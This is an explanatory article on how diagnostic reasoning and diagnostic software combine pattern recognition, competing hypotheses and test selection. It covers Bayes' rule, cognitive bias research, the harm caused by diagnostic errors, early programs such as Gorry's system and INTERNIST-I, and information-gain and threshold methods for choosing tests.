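# Medical diagnosis systems that combine pattern recognition, competing hypotheses and requested tests, and how safe they are

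## How does a diagnosis combine recognition, comparison and testing?

Medical diagnosis means finding the disease that explains a patient's illness. Physicians do this by questioning and examining the patient and ordering tests. Since the 1960s, programmers have tried to write software that does part of this work, using steps borrowed from physicians. The simplest programs match a list of symptoms to a disease. Others recognise a likely disease, keep alternatives under consideration, and request the answer or test result that would distinguish between them. The newest of these run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to text.

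### A patient with chest pain

A 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pain in the middle of his chest that began an hour ago. He is sweating and has smoked for most of his life. Each of these facts is a finding, which is any observation about a patient, such as a symptom, an examination sign or a test result. The physician immediately thinks of a heart attack. She has seen this group of findings many times and uses pattern recognition, going directly from the findings to a disease without weighing alternatives.

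Other diseases can look similar. He may have a blood clot lodged in the arteries of his lungs (a pulmonary embolism) or a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery (an aortic dissection). The diseases she still considers possible make up the differential diagnosis. To choose among them, she considers what findings to expect from each and looks for those that would separate them, which is hypothesis testing. His sweating doesn't help much, because any of the three diseases could cause it. She needs a discriminating test, which is a question, examination or investigation whose result she expects to differ between the diseases.

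So she records the electrical activity of his heart with an electrocardiogram (ECG) and measures his blood pressure in both arms. Suppose the ECG shows nothing typical of a heart attack, and the pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right. A torn aorta can cause that difference, so she now considers dissection more likely. She orders a scan of the aorta before giving him blood-thinning drugs, which help in a heart attack but can be disastrous if the aorta has torn.

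Physicians miss some of the diseases that look like a heart attack more often than they miss heart attacks themselves. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* that physicians miss or diagnose late 1.5% of heart attacks, 20.4% of clots in the veins and lungs, and 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and dissections. The last estimate is uncertain, with a range of 21% to 52%.

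### What a test result does to a probability

How far one result should move the physician depends on how good the test is and on what she had reason to believe beforehand. The pretest probability is how likely the disease is before she knows the result. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Bayes' rule combines them:

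probability of disease after a positive result = (sensitivity × pretest probability) ÷ [(sensitivity × pretest probability) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − pretest probability)]

Suppose the pretest probability is 10% and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without the disease, 90 also test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 90 in 180, or 50%, chance of having the disease. A negative result is more conclusive, because 10 patients with the disease and 810 without it test negative, so the chance of disease is 10 in 820, or about 1%.

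A likelihood ratio gives the same answers with less arithmetic. It is the probability of a result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it, so a result with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of disease unchanged. Here a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and a negative result has one of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. A pretest probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies those odds by 9, giving even odds (50%), and a negative result multiplies them by one ninth, giving odds of 1 to 81 (about 1%).

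The probability of disease before the test matters as much as the test itself. The same positive result would mean a 90% chance of disease if this pretest probability were 50%, but only about an 8% chance if it were 1%.

When there are several candidate diseases, the physician applies the rule to all of them together. They multiply the probability of each disease by the chance of seeing the finding if the patient has that disease, then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation for the uneven blood pressure, using invented numbers.

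| Disease | Before | Chance of uneven pressure with this disease | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 41% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 12% |
| Aortic dissection | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 47% |

One measurement has moved dissection from last place to first, but not by enough to settle the diagnosis, so she still wants the scan. The table also can't show that a disease is missing from the list, because the rescaling always divides 100% among the diseases that are on it. If the man actually has an inflamed lining of the heart, which nobody listed, its probability stays at zero however many tests he has.

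### How physicians actually reason

The cycle of guessing, testing and revising is Bayesian in form, according to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a 2026 review, but clinicians mostly use rules of thumb and ready-made schemas instead of calculating probabilities.

In the 1970s, psychologists began to study how physicians diagnose by watching physicians and students think aloud as they worked on simulated patients. Arthur Elstein and his colleagues published the best-known of these studies in 1978. They found that physicians form hypotheses very early, when they know little about the case, and that an experienced physician's first few guesses will probably include a correct one. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, quotes their explanation that human memory is too small to hold everything about a case and that a search with no target has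 no stopping point. An early guess replaces the open question "What is the patient's illness?" with closed questions about whether it is one disease or another. Jerome Kassirer and Anthony Gorry, whom Pople also quotes, saw the same thing in tape recordings of physicians taking a history. Once a physician had a disease in mind, they used it as a model for judging each new fact and deciding what to ask next.

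A shortlist can also make a finding informative when it would otherwise mean little. Pople's example is a protein from the hepatitis B virus in a patient's blood. Many healthy people carry the virus, so the protein alone does not imply disease. But if the patient has serious liver disease and the physician is already choosing between kinds of liver inflammation, the same result may establish the cause.

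The researchers had hoped to find the method that makes someone an expert and then teach it, but *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that medical students already used the same method as experienced physicians. The physicians had better hypotheses. Success on one case also didn't predict success on the next, which suggests that diagnosis depends on what a person knows about the particular disease rather than on a general skill.

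Once physicians have formed an early hypothesis, Pople writes, they tend to accept data that fit it without much scrutiny, but they recheck data that do not fit, attribute them to another problem or dismiss them as irrelevant. This leads to two common errors. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first diagnosis considered when later evidence arrives. The physician in the example would be anchoring if she saw the uneven blood pressure and blamed the cuff. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence for it. She would make that error if she never measured the second arm because she felt sure of a heart attack. Pople thought omissions of this kind were the more likely danger, because a physician with the wrong problem in mind does not ask the questions that would correct the mistake.

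### Fast thinking, slow thinking and missing knowledge

Croskerry (2009), in *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*, explained such errors using psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and analytical. In his model, physicians respond with System 1 when they recognise a patient's findings, as most do with the rash of shingles, and have to use System 2 when they do not. He gives the example of headache, which could be caused by muscle tension, migraine, meningitis or bleeding around the brain, and only a systematic search will distinguish these. With practice, physicians come to use System 1 for cases that once required System 2, so a student who does not recognise their first shingles rash will diagnose it automatically after seeing enough cases.

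Either system can overrule the other. If the rash crosses the midline of the body, which shingles normally does not do, deliberate checking should make the physician reconsider. A physician who knows a sound rule for estimating the probability of a pulmonary embolism may also set it aside because of a feeling. Croskerry regards intuition as usually right but occasionally catastrophic, especially when a patient has an unusual form of a disease or when one disease resembles another. He cites a large study of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, in which the diagnostic error rate was ten times as high among patients without chest pain. Fatigue weakens deliberate checking, and he cites a fivefold rise in errors among physicians short of sleep. His table of the two systems lists errors as "relatively common" in the intuitive system and "rare" in the deliberate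 one.

Geoff Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) reject that last contrast in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*. They accept that fast and slow thinking both exist, but argue that both produce errors, and that the cause is the physician's lack of relevant knowledge or failure to recall it. For example, pausing to reflect won't help a physician who has never learned that a torn aorta can make blood pressure uneven.

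*Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which physicians saw ECGs and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and one second and judged each normal or abnormal. They were right about 70% to 83% of the time, and longer exposures helped only a little. In a second experiment, the physicians had between one and 20 seconds to make a diagnosis. Extra time increased both correct detections and false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed between five and 20 seconds.

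Training people to distrust their intuition has not worked well. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught a randomly chosen group of senior medical students to watch for biases in their own thinking, and the group made as many diagnostic errors as students without the training. Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked physicians with a special interest in diagnostic error to identify biases in written cases. The physicians agreed with each other no more than expected by chance, and they found twice as many biases when the last sentence of a case revealed that the diagnosis was wrong. "Anchoring" and "premature closure" describe real mistakes, but they should be used cautiously as explanations because they are easy to apply to a case once the outcome is known.

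This evidence is stronger against bias training than against deliberation. Looking at an X-ray for another ten seconds gives a physician no new findings. The timed experiments did not test deliberation that leads to further tests, such as the second blood pressure reading and the scan in the chest-pain case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, takes the middle position that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree. That seems about right on present evidence.

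### How much harm diagnostic error does

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that 795,000 people in the United States (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000) die or become permanently disabled each year after a physician misses a dangerous disease or diagnoses it late. The researchers used hospital and cancer-registry data from 2012 to 2014 to estimate the yearly cases of 15 major vascular diseases, infections and cancers. They then multiplied by the share of cases that physicians miss and the share of those errors that end in serious harm. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a miss rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 errors, of which about 94,000 end in death or lasting disability. Adding the less common diseases in the same three categories brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm from diagnostic errors to these categories, so the researchers divided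 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

The weakest step in the estimate is the one from error to harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) point out in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* that this step rests on five studies, with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the five asked physicians to recall an error, and people are more likely to remember errors that ended badly. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think a more cautious calculation, which counts only the main diagnosis for each hospital stay, is probably closer to the truth. It gives 549,000 serious harms a year. They also prefer to say that errors "contributed to" these harms, since some of the patients might have died even with a prompt diagnosis. The lower figure is still enormous, and it leaves out harm from unnecessary tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled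 the patient, which matters for any program that asks for more tests.

Researchers have also counted errors directly, on a much smaller scale. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a 2026 study, found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital patients (15%). Forty-three of the 52 were harmed, including five who suffered major harm.

### Why a program might need both modes

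Recognition is quick and usually right, but it fails when a heart attack causes no chest pain or when a torn aorta looks like a heart attack. Comparison can catch those cases, but it is slow and can only include diseases that someone has thought of, so it depends on recognition or another source to supply the candidates.

Pople thought this explained why physicians had so rarely used the diagnostic programs of the 1960s and 1970s. In evaluations, many of those programs did as well as experienced clinicians within their own specialties. But they started from a fixed list of diseases, so the physician had to know already which list was right. A physician who knows that seldom needs help, because the hard cases are those in which nobody is sure which diseases to consider.

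A computer can hold thousands of diseases in memory and does not get tired, so it avoids some of the limits that push people towards early guesses. It still cannot put a patient through every test, so, like a physician, it needs a shortlist to decide what to find out next.

How such a program can help most depends on why physicians make errors, which is disputed. If Croskerry is right, it is most useful for checking a first impression, whereas if Norman and his colleagues are right, it helps most by naming a disease the physician did not know or had forgotten. *Augmentation or erosion?* leans towards the second view and predicts the most benefit from software that supplies missing knowledge and helps physicians choose between possible diseases. None of the studies it covers tested that prediction directly.

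## How did the first diagnostic programs combine the three?

By the mid-1960s, several programs could apply Bayes' rule to a patient's findings. Homer Warner and his colleagues had written one for congenital heart disease (heart defects present from birth) that scored about as well as two physicians on 83 cases. But a physician had to collect every finding before starting the program, which then turned them into probabilities in one step, so it could not advise skipping an unnecessary X-ray.

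*A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) described a program that started from a few findings, estimated which diseases were likely, chose a test for the physician to run, and repeated the cycle with the result. It was Anthony Gorry's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he later studied recordings of physicians at work.

### Gorry's three functions

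The program stored how common each disease was and how often each relevant finding occurred in it. It also stored a cost for every test and a loss for every possible misdiagnosis, both in the same units. Three parts of the program used this information.

The pattern-sorting function decided which findings belonged together. Suppose a patient has a fever, a severe cough and a sore right ankle. The program's entry for tuberculosis does not include sore ankles, so the program treats the probability of a sore ankle in tuberculosis as zero. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so this single zero would eliminate tuberculosis, even though people with tuberculosis can also hurt their ankles. To avoid this, the function sorted the findings into groups, each of which at least one disease could explain completely, and kept separate probabilities for each group. It then worked on one group and kept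 the others for later.

The program chose which group of findings to pursue first by the seriousness of the possible diseases as well as their probability. In a small invented problem with six diseases, it pursued a single finding before a group of three because the single finding implied a 24% chance of a disease that would be very harmful to miss. Gorry tested this function much less than the other two.

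The inference function applied Bayes' rule to each new finding. In its simple form, this calculation assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known, so if two findings usually occur together, the program counts nearly the same evidence twice. Gorry therefore let users define combinations, such as a rash that appears two days after a fever, and give each combination a single probability.

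For each available test, the test-selection function worked out the possible results, how likely each was, and how each would change the probabilities of the diseases. It then calculated the expected loss from misdiagnosis if the physician stopped after that test, and added the cost of the test. The program recommended the test with the lowest total, or stopping if no test was worth its cost.

The closest these programs came to a physician's instant recognition of shingles was a lookup, in which each finding retrieved the diseases known to cause it. Gorry did not mind the difference, because he wanted methods that suited a computer, whether or not physicians used them.

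### Why the program looked only one test ahead

The best first test may depend on which tests could follow it, so in principle the program should compare whole sequences. With ten yes-or-no tests, there are 10 choices for the first test and two possible results, which makes 20 situations. Each of those leaves nine tests with two results, which makes 360 situations after two tests. In general:

number of situations after k tests = 2ᵏ × n! ÷ (n − k)!

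Here n is the number of tests available, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For ten tests, the formula gives 5,760 situations after three tests and 967,680 after five. Gorry's heart-disease problem had 33 tests. Even if each had only two results, there would be more than 900 million situations after five tests.

Gorry's program usually looked one test ahead and considered only tests relevant to the leading disease. This made the calculation manageable, but the program could miss two tests that were useful only in combination. Gorry tried searching further ahead in the heart-disease problem, but it took too much computing.

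Gorry also tried a shortcut that saved more time. If a test looked unhelpful early on, the program ignored it until no other useful tests remained. For bone tumours, this cut the average number of situations examined from 243 to 150. But in one case that the standard version had diagnosed correctly, the program settled on the wrong tumour and gave it a probability of 73%. Gorry compared the shortcut to a diagnostician who seizes on a first view and gives it up reluctantly, which amounts to a form of anchoring.

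### Fewer tests, much the same answers

Gorry tested the program on 12 real patients with bone tumours, each tumour being one of nine types, and compared its answers with a pathologist's diagnosis. He first gave it all the findings at once, then let it choose tests after a fixed opening set. He did the same with nine patients investigated for congenital heart disease, using 35 categories, including a normal heart.

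| | Bone tumours (12 patients) | Congenital heart disease (9 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests when given everything | 30 | 33 |
| Tests when choosing in sequence | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Correct when given everything | 10 | 3 |
| Correct when choosing in sequence | 10 | 3 |

The test counts for sequential diagnosis are averages that include the opening set of about nine tests for bone tumours and seven for heart disease. Gorry's own figure of 5.8 tests for heart disease leaves out those seven. He gave no total for correct heart diagnoses, so the figure of three out of nine is a count of the cases in his results in which the true diagnosis had the highest probability.

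One of the bone-tumour cases shows the method at its best. After the opening findings, the program put the probability of chondrosarcoma, a cancer of cartilage, at 42% and that of parosteal sarcoma, a cancer on the outer surface of the bone, at 31%. Its next question was whether the tumour looked solid on the X-ray. It did, which raised the probability of parosteal sarcoma to 91%. Two more tests barely changed this, so the program stopped. The pathologist also diagnosed parosteal sarcoma.

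For bone tumours, sequential diagnosis reached the same 12 diagnoses as using the full set of findings, including the two wrong ones. The average probability it gave its chosen diagnosis was 80%, compared with 85% for the full set. Gorry acknowledged that using fewer findings had little practical benefit here, because nearly all of them came from a single X-ray that the patient needed anyway.

The heart-disease results show why such a program should not be judged by the number of tests it saves. In one patient, it gave the wrong defect a probability of 100% even with all the findings. In another, it gave the true disease a probability of 20% with all the findings, but less than 1% after its shorter sequence of tests. Nine patients are too few to estimate accuracy. The program's probabilities matched those of Warner's program whenever both had all the findings. Choosing tests well could not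 correct errors that came from the stored probabilities or the findings.

The losses assigned to misdiagnosis could also outweigh the evidence. When Gorry assigned a much larger loss to missing chondrosarcoma than to missing other tumours, the program diagnosed it in all seven simulated patients, although only two had it. In one of the other five, its probability was 1%. Gorry thought realistic losses would be very hard to set, partly because the patient, the physician and society might disagree about them.

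### The Present Illness Program

Bayesian programs needed reliable probabilities, which existed for few diseases. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, recall that researchers came to believe the mathematical methods of the 1960s had little practical value outside very narrow fields. In the early 1970s, researchers began to study and imitate experienced physicians. Some wrote expert knowledge as if-then rules, as in MYCIN, a program for infections. Others stored a profile of each disease and compared the patient with it.

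The Present Illness Program, which Stephen Pauker, Gorry, Jerome Kassirer and William Schwartz described in 1976, was of the second kind. After a few findings it proposed some diseases, which guided its next questions. It scored each one by how well the patient matched the disease's profile.

Its weakness appeared when a patient had two diseases. According to Schwartz and his colleagues, the program treated every disease as a competitor of every other, so evidence for a kidney disease would count as a reason to doubt an unrelated lung disease. Pople instead says that the program judged each disease separately against a fixed threshold, and that its list of results did not show which diseases were alternatives and which might be present together.

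### INTERNIST-I and its scores

Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician, developed INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh to solve that problem across all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program worked. By then it held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings.

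Each finding had three weights. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested a particular disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with that disease had the finding. Its import, also from 1 to 5, measured how much the finding needed an explanation, whatever the disease. The developers chose these numbers by judgement after reading the medical literature, which rarely contained exact figures.

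The program converted the weights into points and added them up for each disease.

| Situation | Weight used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding is present and the disease explains it | Evoking strength | +1 | +4 | +10 | +20 | +40 | +80 |
| Finding is expected in the disease but absent | Frequency | n/a | −1 | −4 | −7 | −15 | −30 |
| Finding is present but the disease does not explain it | Import | n/a | −2 | −6 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

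For example, a patient who might have alcoholic hepatitis, which is liver inflammation caused by drinking, has jaundice (4 points), small spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (10), fever (1) and loss of appetite (1). He also has a weak leg. This has an import of 3 and the disease does not explain it, so the program subtracts 10 points, leaving 6. If he has a history of chronic alcoholism, the program adds 10 and the score is 16. If he is known to have no such history, it subtracts 15 and the score is −9. The program also adds a bonus if it has already diagnosed something linked to the disease.

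After ranking the diseases, the program looked for competitors of the leading one. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. For example, if one disease explains a patient's jaundice and enlarged liver and another explains only the jaundice, they compete, because adding the second explains nothing more. If the second also explains the patient's failing kidneys, the patient might have both diseases, so the program left the second out of the comparison. It also set aside any findings that the leading disease did not explain and came back to them later.

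The next step depended on how close the competitors were:

- If the leading disease had no competitors, or was at least 90 points ahead, the program diagnosed it.
- If it was 46 to 89 points ahead, the program looked for findings that would confirm it. The developers called this pursuing.
- If two to four diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked questions that would separate their scores. This was discriminating.
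- If five or more were that close, it tried to rule some out by asking about findings that nearly always accompany them.

The program generally requested the patient's history first, then the physical examination, and then laboratory tests, starting with the cheapest and safest. After making a diagnosis, it removed the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest. It could also leave a group of competing diagnoses unresolved when it ran out of useful questions.

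The program therefore judged a disease by its lead over its competitors, whatever its own score. Sherman (1981), in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*, tested whether this helped. He built versions of INTERNIST-I and the Present Illness Program that shared the same knowledge of birth defects, and ran both on 35 cases. According to the results quoted by Pople, the INTERNIST-I version diagnosed 34 cases correctly and reached no conclusion in the other. The Present Illness Program version diagnosed 30 correctly, reached no conclusion in four, and named a wrong condition in two, including one that it also diagnosed correctly. The difference was not statistically significant. In both wrong diagnoses, another condition had almost the same score, so a rule requiring a clear lead would have made the program wait. In three of the four undecided cases, the right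 condition was well ahead of the others but missed the fixed threshold because some findings were absent or unrelated.

### A man with fever and jaundice

*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) shows the program working on a real patient, a man admitted to hospital with a severe fever. His physicians had correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people can catch from animals. The user typed in 25 findings, including chronic alcoholism, contact with rabbits or other small mammals, muscle pain, weak legs, jaundice, an enlarged liver and poor kidney function.

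The program first proposed five liver diseases, among them alcoholic hepatitis and cirrhosis. None of the five explained the animal contact, the weak legs or the kidney results, so it set those findings aside. With five candidates, it tried to rule some out by asking whether the jaundice came and went and whether the patient had lost weight. Both answers were no, and infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) replaced cirrhosis on the list.

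The program then asked about four kinds of abdominal pain, and the patient had none of them. That lowered the scores of all the liver diseases, and leptospirosis moved into first place. Leptospirosis explained the animal contact and the weak legs, so the program considered those findings again and set the jaundice aside. The only competitor left was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that affects many organs.

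With two candidates, the program switched to questions that could tell them apart. The man had had shaking chills, which favoured leptospirosis, and his chest X-ray did not show the swollen lymph nodes typical of sarcoidosis. Leptospirosis was now the only candidate within range, so the program pursued it by asking for a specific blood test. The result was positive, and the program diagnosed leptospirosis.

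The program then returned to the jaundice and attributed it to leptospirosis in the liver after more questions and liver tests. It asked at least 20 further questions about the kidneys but did not reach a conclusion.

Pople thought most experienced physicians would have connected the fever, the animal contact and the affected organs from the start. INTERNIST-I was weak at this kind of recognition because it could work on only one group of competing diagnoses at a time. It recovered by rescoring every disease after each round of answers, including those it was not considering. This made it less likely than a person to keep a first impression, but once it made a diagnosis, it could not withdraw it.

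### Nineteen published cases

Miller and his colleagues tested the program on 19 clinicopathological conference cases, which are difficult published hospital cases with confirmed diagnoses. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses and came from the 1969 *New England Journal of Medicine*, a year not used during development. The researchers compared the program with the clinicians who had treated the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and with the experts who had discussed the cases at the conferences.

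| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). The program also made fewer definite diagnoses (22) than the clinicians (31) or the discussants (40). In each group, about three-quarters of the definite diagnoses were correct.

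The choice of cases favoured the program. The researchers reviewed 42 cases and excluded 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from its knowledge base. They argued, correctly, that the program could not diagnose a disease it did not contain, but a hospital could not exclude such patients. The test also gives little evidence of how well the program chose questions, because physicians had already decided what to investigate and the program could obtain only the information they had published.

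INTERNIST-I's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program had diagnosed a disease, it used that disease to explain every finding that matched the disease's profile. One patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure. The program treated the low potassium as a result of the encephalopathy. But low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium.

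It also could not represent time and had little knowledge of anatomy. In one case, it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the patient's stomach, and diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. Two other failures occurred because it could not judge how severe a problem was. Miller and his colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

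### Scores or probabilities?

INTERNIST-I's scoring also counted overlapping evidence more than once. A patient with too much of the pigment bilirubin in the blood will usually have it in the urine as well. The program awarded points for both findings, although the second added almost nothing, and Miller and his colleagues found that this favoured the most common explanation. The evoking strengths probably made the bias worse because, as Pople notes, they tended to reflect how common a disease was. Adding one for every finding therefore counted that fact repeatedly, whereas Bayes' rule counts it once, in the pretest probability.

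In the 1980s, David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz, Bharat Nathwani and their colleagues developed Pathfinder, which used explicit probabilities instead. It helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases from lymph node samples. The team had tried other ways of handling uncertainty before returning to probability. Later versions stored the connections between findings in a network, so that two related findings did not count as independent evidence. The program could also recommend which feature of the sample to examine next.

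Pathfinder's output was easier to interpret than a score, because a probability of 80% can be checked against how often such diagnoses prove correct. But it worked in a much narrower field. A pathologist using it already knew that the problem was in a lymph node, and the program assumed that exactly one of its diseases was present. INTERNIST-I weighed evidence more crudely, but it tackled the harder problem of deciding which diseases to compare.

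### Why physicians rarely used them

By the early 1990s, companies were selling diagnostic programs that covered much of general medicine. In 1994, Eta Berner and her colleagues published a comparison of four of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine*: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-I. On 105 difficult cases supplied by specialists, the programs listed the correct diagnosis 52% to 71% of the time, depending on the program. Only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and the programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the specialists considered reasonable. But each program also added about two relevant diagnoses per case that the specialists had not thought of. A physician could benefit from those suggestions, but had to be able to tell them from the irrelevant ones.

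Building the profiles in INTERNIST-I by hand took 15 person-years, and they still covered only 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Miller and his colleagues calculated that if a patient had three major diagnoses, the chance that the program contained all three was 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Someone also had to revise the profiles as medicine changed.

Entering a case took time too. The user had to describe the patient in the program's exact phrases, such as "LIVER ENLARGED MODERATE". For one patient with liver disease, Miller and his colleagues typed in 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent before the program asked its first question. If the program started with the wrong group of diseases, as it often did in complicated cases, the physician had to answer a series of irrelevant questions.

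Schwartz and his colleagues point out that programs based on disease profiles also could not follow an illness as it changed over time, recognise how one disease altered the signs of another, or allow for the effects of earlier treatment. They could not explain their conclusions to the physician, who remained responsible for the patient. Newer programs were meant to solve these problems by reasoning about causes in the body, but they were too slow to be practical when they did this in detail for every case.

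In 1987, Schwartz and his colleagues wrote that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians. They saw more immediate promise in modest uses. A physician could look up a disease in the INTERNIST-I knowledge base, use its long lists to check for overlooked possibilities, or have a program criticise a treatment plan. They considered criticising a plan far easier than producing one.

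## How should a system choose the next question or test, and when should it stop?

Gorry's program chose tests to reduce the expected harm from misdiagnosis, whereas INTERNIST-I chose questions to reduce uncertainty about which disease was present. Several recent systems that run on language models also aim to reduce uncertainty, partly because it is easier to calculate than expected harm. The two aims often lead to the same test, but they can lead to different ones when an unlikely disease is dangerous.

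### Entropy and information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. *EvoClinician* (2026), which describes a diagnostic program built on language models, applies it to a differential diagnosis:

entropy H = −Σ p(d) × log₂ p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of disease d, and the sum covers every disease on the list. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one disease is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are.

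Suppose a patient has disease A (70%), B (20%) or C (10%). The entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.157 bits.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from asking a question or doing a test. For each possible result, the program works out the new probabilities and their entropy, then weights that entropy by the chance of getting the result:

information gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

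Suppose one test identifies B without error and another does the same for C. The B test has a 20% chance of being positive, which would leave no uncertainty. It has an 80% chance of being negative, which would leave A at 87.5% and C at 12.5%, an entropy of 0.544 bits. The expected entropy after the test is therefore 0.8 × 0.544, or 0.435 bits, and the information gain is 0.72 bits. The same calculation gives 0.47 bits for the C test. The C test gains less because C is rarer, so its result will usually be negative and change the probabilities little.

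Information gain is an average, so a single result can leave a physician less certain than before. In the chest-pain case at the start, the uneven blood pressure raised the entropy from 1.16 to 1.40 bits by making a torn aorta about as likely as a heart attack. The measurement was still worth making, because it gave the physician a reason to scan the aorta.

### What a mistake would cost

Now suppose that A clears up without treatment, that missing B causes 5 units of harm, and that missing C causes 100. Treating someone for B or C when they do not have that disease causes 20. Treatment always works if the patient has the disease.

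Without a test, the best choice is to treat nothing. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 5 for missing B plus 0.1 × 100 for missing C, or 11. Treating everyone for C would be worse, with an expected loss of 19.

| | B test | C test |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.72 bits | 0.47 bits |
| If positive | Treat for B, loss 0 | Treat for C, loss 0 |
| If negative | C still possible (12.5%), loss 12.5 | B still possible (22.2%), loss 1.1 |
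| Expected loss | 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 | 0.9 × 1.1 = 1 |

The value of information from a test is the expected improvement in the patient's outcome from acting on the result, less the test's cost and harm. The B test cuts the expected loss from 11 to 10, and the C test cuts it from 11 to 1, so if both are free, the B test is worth 1 and the C test is worth 10. The C test would still be the better choice if it cost 5 and the B test cost nothing.

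A program that maximised information gain would run the B test first. But the most informative test may not be the safest choice, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, so doubt between two harmless diseases counts as much as doubt between a harmless disease and a fatal one.

*EvoClinician* measures efficiency by dividing information gain by the price of the test, but this does not solve the problem. If the two tests cost the same, the B test still scores higher. *GraphDx* (2026), which describes another diagnostic program, explains that a full value-of-information calculation takes too much computing during a live consultation. The program instead estimates how much each finding varies between the candidate diseases and divides by the cost of the test. Using information gain also spares developers from putting numbers on harm, which Gorry found so hard, but it amounts to assuming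 that every missed disease is equally bad.

### Treatment and testing thresholds

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who had both worked on the Present Illness Program, found a simpler way to account for harm in the decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they considered one disease, one treatment and one test, and asked at what probabilities of disease a physician should test, treat or do neither.

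If no test is available, the physician should treat once the expected benefit of treatment outweighs its expected harm. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Harm is the loss from treating someone without the disease, and benefit is the loss that treatment prevents in someone with it. In the example, the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 100), or 17%, for disease C, and 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%, for disease B. The B test achieves so little because a negative result raises the probability of C only from 10% to 12.5%, still below the 17% threshold, so the physician leaves C untreated whatever the result.

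A treatment threshold also reflects a judgement about harm. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, setting the threshold at a 5% probability of disease implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone who doesn't have it.

An imperfect test divides the treatment threshold into two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that they should treat without testing. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both, where Se is the test's sensitivity, Sp is its specificity, and the test loss combines its cost and any harm it does:

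testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × harm + test loss] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × harm + Se × benefit]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × harm − test loss] ÷ [Sp × harm + (1 − Se) × benefit]

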